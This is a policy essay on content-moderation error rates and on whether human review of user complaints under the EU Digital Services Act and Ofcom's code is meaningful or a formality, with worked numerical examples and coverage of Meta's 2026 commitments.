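The second platform looks better on both published measures, but its users are worse off.

In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 may have been mistakes. A rate based on successful appeals would almost certainly have been lower, because many people never appeal. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Meta was worse than another company by comparing this estimate with the other company's appeal figures.

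A platform's error rate also depends on the mix of content it removes. If software is wrong about 1% of the spam it removes and 15% of the hate speech, the overall error rate is 2.4% when 90% of removals are spam and the rest are hate speech, and 8% when removals are split evenly between the two.

Companies have had to use common templates for data from July 2025 onwards, which makes their reports easier to compare. But platforms can still differ in how likely their users are to appeal and in their mix of posts.

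The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report their moderation software's accuracy by language. Meta's claim that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people omits this breakdown, among other details. But the Act doesn't require an error rate for human reviewers, so a company that replaces people with software can publish the software's accuracy without a human figure to compare it with.

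### Fourteen factors and two laws

*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on when human involvement in content moderation is meaningful, since having a person in the process isn't enough to make a difference. It is an integrative review, which combines different kinds of studies into a common framework. It identifies 14 factors that influence meaningful human involvement and notes that disciplines differ considerably in what they mean by a "human in the loop". This kind of review usually can't measure how much each factor contributes.

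*Human in the Loop?*, a research project at HIIG, Mahlow's institute in Berlin, gives examples of such conditions, including people's qualifications, their ability to influence the automated process, and liability rules. Its study of bank loans also looked at whether staff could fully review an automated decision, could only make changes, or had to follow preset criteria.

The table compares the two laws on those three conditions, plus two that mattered in the moderation experiments and pilots: time and the review screen.

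| Condition | Digital Services Act | Ofcom's illegal content code |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Complaints need "appropriately qualified" staff | Paid moderators get training and materials |
| Power to change the result | The company must reverse a decision that a complaint shows to be wrong | The company should undo a decision after a successful appeal |
| Liability | Fines on the company of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Fines on the company of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
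| Time | Complaints need timely and diligent handling, with no minimum time | Targets for speed and accuracy, with resources to match |
| What the reviewer sees | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The last row shows a serious gap. Even a highly qualified reviewer can review a post badly if its caption is missing or if they see the software's verdict too early. HIIG has published a voluntary code of conduct on how people and machines should share moderation decisions, and in November 2025 it presented its proposal to a working group of the EU's regulators.

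### Does a person have to read every complaint?

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that the EU's complaint rule doesn't require companies to have a person look at each case, and that companies shouldn't do so. The natural reading of the rule, however, is that a person does look at each case.

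They argue that "supervision" can mean overseeing a system. An introductory passage of the Act also calls for human review of complaint-handling "systems", without mentioning each complaint. This is a reasonable reading of that passage, but the rule itself is about decisions. If software rejects 1,000 complaints and experts check 50, the software seems to have made the other 950 decisions alone.

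Their practical argument is that overworked reviewers with strict quotas will approve whatever the software decided. Automation bias makes this more likely. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts to examine representative samples, find out why the software makes mistakes and correct it. A person would still carefully review the most serious cases, such as the loss of an entire account.

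Griffin and Stallman also consider the volume of complaints unmanageable, and point out that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. That figure isn't limited to the EU, though, and only some users complain. The EU database recorded 353 million decisions in its first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day across eight platforms. If a hypothetical 3% of these led to complaints, staff would have about 106,000 to read each day. This would take about 76 people working seven hours each if they spent 18 seconds on each complaint, or about 1,260 people if they spent five minutes.

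Even the larger number looks affordable for eight of the world's biggest platforms, since Facebook alone had about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. Handling complaints from people whose reports failed and covering every language would add to the work, but the main difficulty seems to be paying for five minutes of review instead of 18 seconds.

Having experts review a sample of complaints also does little for users whose complaints are not in the sample. Suppose software wrongly rejects 10,000 of 100,000 complaints, and experts read a random 1,000. They will find about 100 of the mistakes, and the other 9,900 users will still be without their posts. A company could help many of those users by fixing the software and running it again on all the old complaints. Griffin and Stallman's proposal would be much stronger with that step, and it could work alongside individual review.

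### How a human check becomes a formality

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers catch mistakes. The Commission's 2020 impact assessment for the Act noted that wrongful removals and appeals rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms had fewer reviewers and relied more on software. That software is now old, so the comparison may not hold for current language models.

An Oversight Board case from Pakistan better illustrates what a useful check involves. In May 2023, a news outlet shared a video of a politician calling for the hanging of public officials, including himself. Meta's systems flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement. A single rushed reviewer could easily have taken it down, but two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules, so policy and subject experts examined it and decided that it could stay up. The Oversight Board later agreed.

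A rushed check may even make a company's published figures look better. Suppose 300 of 1,000 complaints are justified. One company's staff have time to read each complaint properly, and they uphold 240 of the justified complaints and 70 of the unjustified ones. A second company's staff have a few seconds per case and nearly always accept the software's decision. They reverse 5% of decisions more or less at random, which upholds 15 justified complaints and 35 unjustified ones.

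Both companies can claim that people decided every complaint. The first company reports reversing 31% of disputed decisions and the second 5%, so a reader might well conclude that the second company's software makes fewer mistakes.

EU and UK law also cover training and measurement, but the EU rules are only a partial safeguard. A company must disclose the training it gives, but even a long course doesn't help reviewers who have no time to apply it. The company also doesn't have to publish how accurate its complaint staff are.

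Ofcom's code handles this better because it includes accuracy targets for appeals as well as first decisions. A company that measured accuracy properly would soon notice that its staff were missing 285 of 300 justified complaints. But a company that sets its own target can set it too low. In the example, 70% of complaints are unjustified, so staff who rejected every complaint would be right 70% of the time and meet a 65% target.

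Hidden tests that use complaints about decisions already known to be wrong would be harder to pass, but neither law specifically requires them.

### Meta's commitments to the Commission

In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed. The user in Lyon, for example, couldn't explain the joke. A reviewer who has only the information the software had is less likely to spot its mistake.

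On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises to improve its reporting and complaint systems legally binding, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. Peers explains that a platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to such commitments before the Commission reaches a final decision.

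Better complaint forms should give reviewers more information about each complaint, but they will probably also increase the number of complaints. If Meta doesn't add staff, reviewers will have less time for each one, which could make careful review harder.

On December 4, 2026, the European Commission opened an evaluation that covers how well the rules on complaint handling and independent dispute bodies work (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). It should finish by November 2027. The Commission could use it to collect information missing from the public reports, such as how long staff spend on a complaint and how many known mistakes they catch.
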